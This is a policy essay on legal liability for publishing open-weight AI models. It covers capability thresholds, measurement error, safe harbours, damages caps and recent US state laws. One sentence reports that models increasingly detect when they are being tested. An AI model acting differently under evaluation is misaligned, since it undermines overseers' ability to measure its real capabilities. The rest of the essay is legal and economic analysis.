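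The 2026 framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai attempts a common approach. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers may publish green models in full, but should release yellow ones in stages or only to selected users and withhold red ones. The framework recommends a lower capability threshold for open weights than for hosted models, because a hosted model's safeguards reduce some of the risk. It also recommends that testers cover more than fine-tuning, since people can merge a model with others, compress it or edit its weights directly.

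Z.ai followed this pattern when it released GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model under controlled conditions, then Z.ai widened access and opened an API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to reach an overall judgement by weighing where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a capable attacker could get out of it and how well society could withstand the harm. Their framework gives developers no figure to check, so two careful companies could put the same model in different zones. It is a sensible guide to thinking, but legally it is closer to reasonable care than to a speed limit.

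### What a clear line offers a developer

Suppose a law went further than any of these frameworks. It names a test, sets the line at 50 points out of 100, and provides that nobody who publishes a model scoring less than 50 is liable for its misuse. (A threshold without such a safe harbour would leave ordinary negligence law in force below the line.)

In the earlier example, a 30% chance of a wrong verdict led a developer to keep its weights private, at a cost to society of $30 million. If its model scores 35, the new law removes that risk and the developer publishes. Hindsight bias also no longer matters much, because a court that knows about the disaster only has to look up the score. A claimant also cannot compare the developer's precautions with those of companies that host their models.

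Under a capability threshold, developers also benefit from precautions that make no difference under a compute threshold. A developer whose model would score 55 could remove dangerous biology from its training data to try to bring the score below 50. One such method that Casper and colleagues discuss used less than 1% of the model's training compute. Results vary, though. OpenAI removed about half of several biology-related datasets from gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering out whole fields of science seems to work better than filtering out narrow topics.

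A capability threshold makes the law clear to a developer, but it does not resolve doubt about what the developer's model can do. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, distinguishes doubt about what the law says from doubt about the facts and doubt about how the law applies to them. He thinks people worry too much about the first kind, given how common the other two are.

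### When the test is imprecise

Calfee and Craswell saw that this kind of doubt could have the same effect as a vague law. The economist Peter Diamond had modelled courts that apply a legal standard everyone knows but measure each person's conduct with random error. Calfee and Craswell pointed out that in this model a small change in conduct alters the chance of liability just as it would if the measurement were exact and the standard uncertain.

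For a model, let c be the score it would get from a perfect test. The real test gives c plus an error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 points. With the line at 50, the chance of a reading over the line is

Φ((c − 50) ÷ 6)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose instead that the test is perfect, but a court will choose the line afterwards from a normal distribution centred on 50 with the same standard deviation. The chance that the model turns out to be over the line is given by exactly the same formula.

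| Model's true score | Chance of a reading over 50, standard deviation 6 | Chance of a reading over 50, standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 40 | 5% | almost 0 |
| 45 | 20% | 5% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 55 | 80% | 95% |
| 60 | 95% | almost 100% |

A developer that will accept at most a 5% chance of a test score above the threshold of 50 must therefore keep its model's true score at or below about 40. Models with true scores between 40 and 50 are lawful, but this developer will not build them for open release. The test also gives a model with a true score of 55 a one in five chance of passing.

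Errors of this size are realistic. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their tests had margins of error several percentage points wide, which made it hard to tell whether two models were equally capable. In their paper, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the tacit-knowledge test, but o3 had the highest score in OpenAI's model card, which came out the same month and covered a slightly later version of gpt-oss.

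The timing of the test affects who bears the error. If the law treats the developer's own result as final, a reading of 49 permits release, and the developer faces uncertainty only while it is deciding what to train. If a regulator can test the model again, a reading below 50 gives the developer less assurance. Suppose the developer gets 44 and knows nothing else about its model. The regulator's reading still has a 24% chance of exceeding 50, because the second test adds its own error. The developer would need a reading of 36 to reduce that chance to 5%.

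People can measure and reduce test error, unlike uncertainty about how a jury will view reasonable care. If the errors are independent, averaging four tests halves the standard deviation, and the cautious developer can then go up to about 45. But repeating the test does not remove error that comes from the choice of questions or the testers' skill. If these shared causes alone produce a standard deviation of 4 points, compared with 6 in total, the developer's limit rises only to about 43 even with unlimited repetition.

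### The jump at the line

The margin a developer leaves below the threshold depends on what it would lose by crossing it. Suppose each extra point of capability is worth $1 million to the developer, and a reading over 50 would cost it $100 million because it could not publish the weights. If readings have a standard deviation of 6, the developer stops at about 38, where one more point would raise the chance of crossing by one percentage point. That adds an average loss of $1 million, which cancels the gain. If the standard deviation is 3, the developer stops at about 43.

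If crossing the threshold costs the developer only $10 million, the same noisy test does not deter it from adding capability. One more point raises the chance of crossing by at most about 6.6 percentage points, for an expected cost of at most about $0.66 million, which is always less than the developer gains from that point. Imprecise tests, like vague standards, can therefore make developers too cautious or not cautious enough.

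Even with a perfectly accurate test, a developer's compliance costs jump at the threshold. If the threshold were a score of 50, each extra point were worth $1 million to the developer, and the law required $10 million of audits and paperwork for every model above the threshold, a developer planning a model at 55 would gain $5 million from the extra points and lose $10 million. It would therefore stop at 50, as would any developer aiming between 50 and 60, while those aiming above 60 would pay. SB 1047 had a similar jump at 10^26 operations, where a developer went from no duties under the bill to all of them. These jumps lead developers to give up some useful capability, but also encourage them to find ways to make models better without making them more dangerous.

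Lawmakers are likely to add a safety margin of their own. If experts think danger begins at about 60 and tests might underestimate a model, a regulator may set the line at 50, especially because nobody can recall published weights. A developer that adds its own ten-point margin will release nothing above 40, and the public loses every model between 40 and 60, although none of them is dangerous. The regulator could allow for this by setting the line higher, as Calfee and Craswell suggested for vague standards. But developers with less to lose would add no margin, and the higher line would let them release models that are too risky.

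### Harmless models over the line and dangerous ones under it

A capability threshold does not account for the benefits of a release. Suppose two models both score 55 on a test and each carries $20 million of expected harm, but one would bring the public $500 million of benefits and the other $10 million. A threshold below 55 would block both, while a court applying reasonable care could, at least in principle, distinguish between them. Such cases will be common because the knowledge that helps someone fix a failed virus experiment is useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers.

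A model can also be more dangerous than its score suggests. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for the difficult steps of an attack. Its hacking puzzles covered cryptography well, but the training set included no zero-days, which are software flaws that the developers do not yet know about. Wallace and colleagues add that two models with equal scores may differ in how easily people can fine-tune and run them. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. A model that needs a data centre might get the same score but be useful to far fewer criminals.

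An agency could correct some of these mistakes by writing more detailed rules, with separate thresholds for each hazard, model size and kind of input. Muchmore argues that beyond some point, extra complexity makes the law less certain. People also press for exceptions when a rule seems unjust, and somebody has to decide who qualifies for each one. He also warns that arguments for legal certainty are often really about who benefits. A threshold just above the strongest open models would benefit the companies that publish them, while one just below would benefit companies that sell hosted access.

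### How hard the developer tests

A threshold on tested capability gives a developer a reason to test less thoroughly. Suppose a model scores 42 on a quick test and 54 on a thorough one that includes fine-tuning and good tools. If the threshold lies between those scores and the law accepts either test, a developer that spends more on testing loses the right to publish the weights. Under a duty of reasonable care, a claimant could argue that skipping the thorough test was careless.

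Even an honest developer may test too little. OpenAI describes its hacking scores as likely lower bounds, because better tools or techniques could get stronger results from the model. If testers miss 8 points of capability on average, a model whose true score is 55 will average 47 in testing. With a standard deviation of 6 and a release threshold of 50, it passes 69% of the time instead of 20%.

A developer that can repeat the test may also report only the result it likes. With four independent tests, a model at 55 has a 60% chance of at least one reading below the threshold. To prevent this, the law would have to require developers to report every test they run, or have someone else do the testing.

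A capability threshold has to define the test as well as the score. OpenAI counted a hacking puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. A threshold of "75% on professional puzzles" would therefore be unclear unless the rule also fixed the number of attempts, the budget for fine-tuning, the tools the model may use and the websites that testers block so that the model cannot look up the answers.

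Thorough testing is expensive, and not every developer will pay for it. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, explains that a precise law improves conduct only if people pay to find out how it applies to them, as a factory does when it tests the chemicals in its waste. People who don't check may give up an activity if they gain little from it, or go ahead if they gain a lot. If the full test costs $2 million, a non-profit laboratory with little income from its model may keep the weights private, even if the model would have scored 20. A large company that expects $500 million of business may publish its weights without testing unless the penalty is heavy.

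Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be impossible with existing methods. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, according to Tse and colleagues. If a law requires proof that a model is below a threshold, developers may be unable to provide it for any strong model. They can comply with a law that requires only a test result below the threshold, but that result becomes weaker evidence as models improve.

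### A line that ages

OpenAI began testing gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 as its main model for comparison. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and their results confirmed OpenAI's view that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

A rule based only on such comparisons would allow more capable models each time anybody published a stronger one. If each release may exceed the previous best by 3 points, ten releases could raise the accepted level by 30 points, although no single developer made a large jump. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise companies to look at a model's absolute risk as well.

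An absolute line has the opposite weakness, because it might protect the public very little once many open models can cross it. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by a year or less, so a line that hosted models cross today will soon affect most of the strongest open ones. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. If a developer abroad has already published a model that scores 55, blocking an American one that scores 52 keeps almost nothing from attackers.

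Tse and colleagues would let the threshold depend on how well society can defend itself. Better computer security, or checks by companies that make DNA to order, could make a previously intolerable capability tolerable. That is reasonable, but a developer has to plan for the threshold that will apply on the day it publishes. If an agency lowers the threshold from 50 to 45 during eight months of training, a model designed to score 47 becomes unlawful to release. Muchmore considers large swings between certainty and uncertainty worse than steady, moderate doubt. An agency could reduce the problem by announcing each change a year ahead, but it would then be leaving a threshold in place after it knows the threshold is wrong.

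A model's measured capability can also rise after release, because attackers may learn to get more out of the same weights. A model that scores 45 at release might score 55 two years later. A threshold would give developers lasting certainty only if the law judged them by the tests available on the day of release. The public would then bear the risk of later discoveries.

### Whether a rule is worth writing for a few releases a year

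Either lawmakers must define careful release in advance or a court must do so afterwards. According to Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), rules cost more to write, but standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. A rule is therefore worth the extra cost of writing it when many people face the same question, as drivers do with a speed limit, while a standard may be cheaper for rare and varied conduct.

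Suppose a government spends $30 million to develop a reliable capability test with expert baselines, and developers spend $2 million per release to apply it. Under a duty of reasonable care, developers spend $4.5 million per release on lawyers and experts, and the remote chance of a trial adds an expected $0.5 million. A threshold rule based on the test therefore saves $3 million per release and recovers its development cost after ten releases. If model capabilities make the test outdated in two years, there must be five relevant releases a year to break even.

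Few releases are relevant. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, but only a handful of new ones each year come near the frontier. Those few also differ from one another. gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use for laboratory work that depends on seeing an experiment. A threshold based on text tests would need new questions and new expert baselines for a model that can interpret photographs, and the government would have to pay much of the $30 million again. By this calculation, a fixed threshold is barely worth writing.

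But putting the line in roughly the right place matters far more than what it costs to write. In the earlier example, society loses $30 million when a developer withholds one worthwhile release out of legal worry, as much as the whole test costs. A clear line that saved even one such release every two years would pay for itself, provided it did not stop as many good releases as it saved or let through a very dangerous one.

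Legal standards normally become clearer with each court decision, but that would happen very slowly here. If each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster and developers make ten such releases a year, courts would see one disaster a century on average. Smaller lawsuits and requests for injunctions would provide some guidance sooner, but little about how much testing is enough to prevent mass casualties.

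Kaplow argues that whether a law works as a rule or a standard depends on what people can know in advance, not on the statute's wording. His example is a law that bans the release of "hazardous" substances without listing them. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the law works almost as if it contained the list. A government institute could make a reasonable-care duty similarly predictable for AI models by publishing tests and expert baselines that judges were known to trust. The duty itself would not change, but a developer could work out most of what it required before releasing the weights.

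## Safe harbours and other designs between a vague duty and a fixed line

Trusted government tests would make a duty of reasonable care more predictable without changing its wording. Legislatures can also change the duty itself by listing what courts must consider, protecting developers that follow a standard, penalising only extreme carelessness, limiting damages, or replacing the care standard with a disclosure requirement.

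The earlier example is a convenient test for these designs. It was a release with $50 million of benefits, $4 million of them for the developer, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $20 billion disaster. Vague liability could stop a risk-neutral or a risk-averse company from publishing, but not one with only $100 million in assets. A good design would lead the first two companies, which can pay for the damage, to publish, and would give the third, which cannot, a reason to be careful.

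### Factors and official guidance

A developer can learn from a list of factors, like the four in SB 1047, which subjects a court will consider, but not how much testing is enough or how a court will weigh a strong protocol against a weak audit. SB 1047's list also left out the public benefits of a release, and adding them might have helped open-weight developers more than any further detail about testing.

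Official guidance can be more specific. An agency could state how many rounds of fine-tuning a developer should try before release, or which biology tests to run. Developers would then know what officials consider good practice, but a court may disagree. Suppose that courts accept compliance with the guidance as sufficient in some cases, and otherwise make mistakes 30% of the time as before. If they accept it in a third of cases, the chance of a mistaken verdict falls to 20%, which is just low enough for the risk-neutral developer to publish. The risk-averse developer, who can tolerate a chance of only about 1.5%, needs courts to accept it in 95% of cases. Guidance can therefore be useful without binding courts, but the most cautious developers will gain little from it unless courts almost always accept it.

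Guidance can also arrive late or change. On 6 October 2026 the Colorado Department of Law issued draft rules for the state's new AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In its cover letter, the department said the Attorney General would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. The Chamber wanted a year's delay, so it had a reason to stress the problem. But an open-weight developer would have more reason to object than most Chamber members, because it cannot withdraw a release if an official's priorities change.

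### Presumptions of reasonable care

Under a rebuttable presumption, a court assumes that a developer took reasonable care if it completed certain steps, unless the other side proves otherwise. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) created one for developers of AI systems that help to make decisions about matters such as jobs, education and healthcare. These developers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". If the Attorney General sued, a developer that had met the law's specific requirements would get the presumption. *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legislature's official summary, lists one requirement as providing a statement of specified information to the businesses that used the system.

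A stronger presumption of reasonable care removes more doubt. In an ordinary negligence case the claimant already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption that only places the burden of proof on the claimant changes little. A presumption that the claimant could overcome only with clear and convincing evidence would protect careful developers much better, but it would also protect careless ones that had completed the required steps.

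Those steps may do little to prevent harm. A developer can hand over every document on Colorado's list and still sell a discriminatory system. An equivalent list for model weights might reward a long safety protocol more than a good test. A presumption can also hurt developers that miss a step, if a jury treats the omission as a sign of carelessness. This may be one reason proposed amendments published by the Colorado General Assembly would have removed the presumption.

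### Safe harbours and audits

A safe harbour makes the protection conclusive. If a developer follows a named standard or passes an audit, nobody can hold it liable for carelessness, even if a jury would have found it careless. This removes doubt about the required level of care and prevents hindsight bias from affecting the result. If an audit costs $1 million, a developer that has taken care and passes can publish, collect its $4 million and owe nothing after a disaster. This suits both risk-averse and risk-neutral developers.

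The safe harbour works only as well as the audit separates careful developers from careless ones. Suppose an auditor passes 95% of careful developers and wrongly passes 20% of careless ones, and that different auditors make independent mistakes. A developer can take the $2 million precaution from the earlier example and usually pass its first audit, or it can skip the precaution and hire one auditor after another until one passes it, which takes five audits on average. If each audit costs $1 million, the total is about $3 million with the precaution and $5 million without it. If each audit costs $200,000, the totals are about $2.2 million and $1 million. Skipping the precaution is cheaper whenever an audit costs less than about $500,000. A legislature could prevent this by making developers report every audit they commission.

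The developer with $100 million has almost no use for a safe harbour. Without the precaution, its chance of causing a disaster is 2 in 1,000, so it would expect to pay only $200,000 even if it were certain to lose in court after a disaster. It will not spend $2 million on the precaution, and more on an audit, to avoid that. Only an audit that the law requires before release would affect its behaviour.

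A developer that meets the standard also has no legal reason to do more. If its engineers discover a cheap safeguard that the standard omits, they can ignore it. A legislature could withdraw the protection from a developer that knew of a serious risk the standard didn't cover, but courts would then have to decide what the developer knew and how serious the risk looked, which would bring back some of the uncertainty.

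A developer that releases open weights may be unable to qualify for a safe harbour. A standard written for hosted models might require developers to monitor users and close the accounts of those who misuse the model, which an open-weight developer could not do. That developer would be outside the harbour, and a claimant could cite the standard as evidence of what careful companies do.

### Gross negligence and damages caps

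A gross-negligence test makes the developer liable only for an extreme departure from reasonable care. The test is still vague, because a jury has to decide what counts as extreme, but it shifts the uncertainty away from the care that a sensible developer would take.

In the earlier worked example, efficient care cost $23 million, and the developer spent about $25 million when courts required $23 million on average, with a standard deviation of $4 million. Suppose a gross-negligence test lowers the average requirement to $10 million with the same spread. A developer that spent the efficient $23 million would now lose fewer than one in 1,000 verdicts instead of half of them, so even a risk-averse company would have little to fear. But the developer no longer has a reason to spend that much. Its cheapest choice is about $15.5 million, which leaves $21 million of expected harm instead of $8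 million and raises the combined cost of care and harm by about $3.5 million. By these figures, saving one good release worth $30 million to society would make up for weaker care on about eight others.

A damages cap limits the amount at stake without changing the standard. If the law limited damages to $2 billion, both developers would publish. A 30% chance of a mistaken verdict would cost the risk-neutral developer $0.6 million on average instead of $6 million. The risk-averse developer would treat the threat as a cost of about $0.7 million instead of $80 million, because the cap removes the enormous losses it fears most.

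Above the cap, however, a rich company behaves like a judgment-proof one. With a $2 billion cap and courts that err 30% of the time in both directions, a developer that skips the $2 million precaution expects to pay $2.8 million in damages. Taking the precaution brings its total expected cost to $2.6 million, so it has only a slight financial reason to be careful. With a $500 million cap, skipping the precaution would cost $0.7 million in expected damages, and the developer would publish without it. A cap also encourages harmful releases along with good ones. Under a $2 billion cap, the victims of a $20 billion disaster would recover a tenth of their losses. The hospital studies suggest that a cap can remove wasteful caution, though malpractice awards are far smaller than the losses considered here.

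Incremental damages also reduce the stakes, but they tie the reduction to the harm, whereas a cap ignores it.

### Disclosure without a care standard

A legislature can also leave reasonable care out of the statute and require developers to publish what they do. A court then asks whether the developer published its safety policy, told the truth and followed the policy. These questions are much easier to answer in advance than the question of whether the policy was good enough.

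A developer can comply with a transparency rule by honestly publishing a poor policy. Anthropic warned Newsom in August 2024 that if transparency were the only requirement, companies could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It wanted to add a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes.

Disclosure does not remove the uncertainty of ordinary negligence law either, unless the statute also limits lawsuits. But it may slowly reduce that uncertainty. If all the leading developers publish their policies, lawyers can see what the industry considers normal and may find it easier to predict what a jury will consider reasonable care. Published policies also supply evidence against a developer that falls short of its own promises.

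The table sets out the likely effects of each design, assuming that courts apply it as written.

| Design | Cautious developers | Careless or judgment-proof developers | Releases with large public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of factors | Little help, since no factor settles the case | Little effect | Protects them only if public benefit is on the list |
| Official guidance | Helps if courts usually accept it | Little effect on those that cannot pay | Saves some, unless it assumes hosted access |
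| Rebuttable presumption | Some help, more if the claimant needs strong evidence | Rewards completed steps, whether or not they reduce harm | Saves some |
| Safe harbour | Strong help for those that qualify | Invites shopping for lenient auditors, and means little to those that cannot pay | Saves many, if open-weight developers can qualify |
| Gross-negligence test | Strong help, but they take less care | Protects ordinary carelessness, and changes nothing for those that cannot pay | Saves many |
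| Damages cap | Strong help, especially for the risk-averse | Weakens the incentive to take care if the cap is low | Saves many, along with some harmful releases |
| Disclosure only | No new care standard to fear, but negligence law still applies | Exposes poor practice without requiring better | Little effect |

These designs have little effect on a developer that cannot pay damages, unless the law requires it to do something before release. A legislature could combine several of them, for example by requiring an audit and capping liability for developers that pass.

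### Who writes the standard

Guidance, safe harbours and audits all need somebody to decide what good practice is. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic argued that AI companies were better placed than most others to do this. It said methods of reducing risk were changing so fast that they resembled research problems, so a detailed rule might soon be wrong. Anthropic preferred "very adaptable regulation", which could use outside auditors, incentives that do not prescribe behaviour, or a requirement to have a safety process without specifying its contents. It thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established, as they are in the aerospace and car industries.

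Anthropic also worried that clumsy rules would discredit the whole effort to prevent AI catastrophes. It had seen a problem with its own preferred tools, because officials could have used SB 1047's rules for auditors to bring in prescriptive standards.

Two of the two to three years had passed by August 2026, and practices for open weights have hardly settled, since companies still disagree about which capabilities should prevent a release. That supports Anthropic's case for waiting, but adaptable rules suit a company that hosts its models better than one that publishes them. When a standard changes, a host can add a filter the next day. An open-weight developer makes one irreversible decision and needs to know on that day what will satisfy the law. Anthropic sells hosted access and already had its own safety policy, so an adaptable rule would have been less of a burden on it than on Meta.

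Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a commentary that supported both the bill and open models, defended flexible standards on similar grounds. It argued that even developers doing their best have no bright lines to follow, so the law should require the care expected of a normal organisation facing such risks. It acknowledged that aggressive courts might read the bill too strictly, but argued that having no safety law was more dangerous. It also argued that regulation was unlikely to deter the big laboratories from racing to build better models. That is probably true of training, but a company can stay in the race while keeping its weights private.

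The companies with the most powerful models will have the most influence over any standard that industry writes, and in 2024 they mainly sold hosted access. Officials may lack the expertise to write the standard themselves, and companies will lobby them. Colorado's 2024 law mixed the two approaches. According to one copy published by the Colorado General Assembly, the Attorney General could designate AI risk-management frameworks, and a developer relying on that part of the law had to prove that it met the requirements.

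### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which reported in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, California enacted SB 53. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

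The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and reviews these measures before making a model available. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. All developers above the computing threshold must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

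SB 53 contains no duty of reasonable care and no ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk. The legislature mentioned care only in its opening findings, where it declared that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The state can penalise a large company for failing to follow its own framework, which gives a self-imposed capability threshold some legal force. But the company chooses the threshold and may change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. One such penalty, even if certain, would not deter a developer that expected $4 million from a release.

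SB 53 makes no exception for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so an open-weight developer must file the same reports as one that hosts its model. But the law does not put open-weight developers at a special disadvantage, because the framework must cover the security of "unreleased" weights and developers need not be able to shut down published copies. Like SB 1047, SB 53 excludes information that people can get elsewhere, but the other source cannot be a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer could point to a textbook but not, as SB 1047 would have allowed, to a small open model.

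The developers least able to compensate victims have the fewest duties. A company above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. The penalty clause applies only to larger companies. Few companies below that revenue line can afford enough computing to reach the threshold.

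Legislators removed several stronger provisions before passing the law. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version required annual outside audits from 2030, a date meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. That version also required developers to explain their reasoning if they released a model that posed a catastrophic risk. By September, legislators had dropped both requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee attributed the narrowing, including the loss of the audits and the lower penalty, to opponents' concerns.

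SB 53 did not settle what reasonable care means in a lawsuit. Its duties add to those under other laws, so somebody injured through a published model can still sue for negligence. The critics' first premise therefore still holds in California, with the small difference that both sides can now read the large developers' safety policies.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado enacted a duty of reasonable care for AI developers, although it addressed discrimination rather than catastrophe. The duty covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", so a developer did not have to anticipate everything that strangers might do with published weights.

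National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 only after publicly asking legislators to revisit it. They repeatedly failed to agree on changes, and the start date moved from February to June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, the maker of Grok, asked a federal court to block Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) lists vagueness among the company's constitutional arguments. xAI argued that the law did not define "reasonable care" and other essential terms, so developers lacked fair notice of their obligations and the Attorney General had almost unlimited discretion. It also argued that the law violated free speech, burdened interstate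 commerce and allowed discrimination in favour of diversity.

The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Its complaint relied only on equal protection and did not adopt the vagueness argument. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the Attorney General confirmed that he would not enforce the old law that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*, 2026). The legislature acted before any court decided whether "reasonable care" was too vague.

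On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Overhauls Its AI Law* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care, compulsory impact assessments and the presumption. Developers must instead document a system's intended uses, known risks and limitations for the businesses that use it, and those businesses must notify consumers and explain unfavourable decisions. Until 2030, the Attorney General must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if correction is possible. This cure period works well for a missing notice but would offer little to a developer whose violation was publishing dangerous weights.

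The new law has no provision on open weights, but it leaves most developers of open-weight models alone. Disclosure duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed the system for these decisions. A developer avoids the discrimination liability described in the act if a business used its system in a way the developer did not intend or advertise. Anyone who turns a published model into a hiring tool takes on the developer's duties for that tool.

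Colorado's law still contains vague terms. It covers systems that "materially influence" a decision, and consumers can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". But the legislature let the Attorney General clarify the first phrase with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. SB 1047 had also tried to combine a standard with guidance.

### New York and federal preemption

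New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI safety, was originally much closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amended law appears to drop the prohibition and rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the website AI Law Tracker.

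Congress could override all of these state laws, a power known as preemption, but in September 2026 Senate negotiators were still working on a draft. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that criticised Colorado's law and set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, as Barnes & Thornburg describe. The order does not itself cancel any state law, and in Colorado government lawyers based their challenge on the Constitution instead of a conflicting federal statute.

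California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting system in place of its own. The law also blocks new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so developers do not face a different standard in each city.

### Whether vagueness was the reason

California and Colorado both moved from duties of care to disclosure, and New York seems to have done the same. Their stated reasons mostly differed from the critics' complaint about vagueness. In California, Newsom objected in his veto to the choice of models and the evidence behind the rules, and the Assembly committee described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations and answer opponents. Legislators did address predictability in one respect, since SB 53 directs a state department to favour definitions that let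 a company determine, before training or release if possible, whether the law covers it. That helps a company know whether it has duties, but the critics complained about not knowing how much care is enough.

Colorado's 2026 law does not include a reason for dropping the duty. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to growing concern about overregulation, which led to a committee whose report recommended the changes. Complaints about overregulation can include complaints about vague duties, and xAI had made that argument in court five weeks before Polis signed the replacement. But the working group behind the new framework had been meeting since the autumn of 2025, so the framework did not originate with the lawsuit, though the lawsuit may have made legislators more willing to pass it.

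The Senate draft still includes a care duty, so a federal statute could bring back the open-ended standard that California and Colorado left out.
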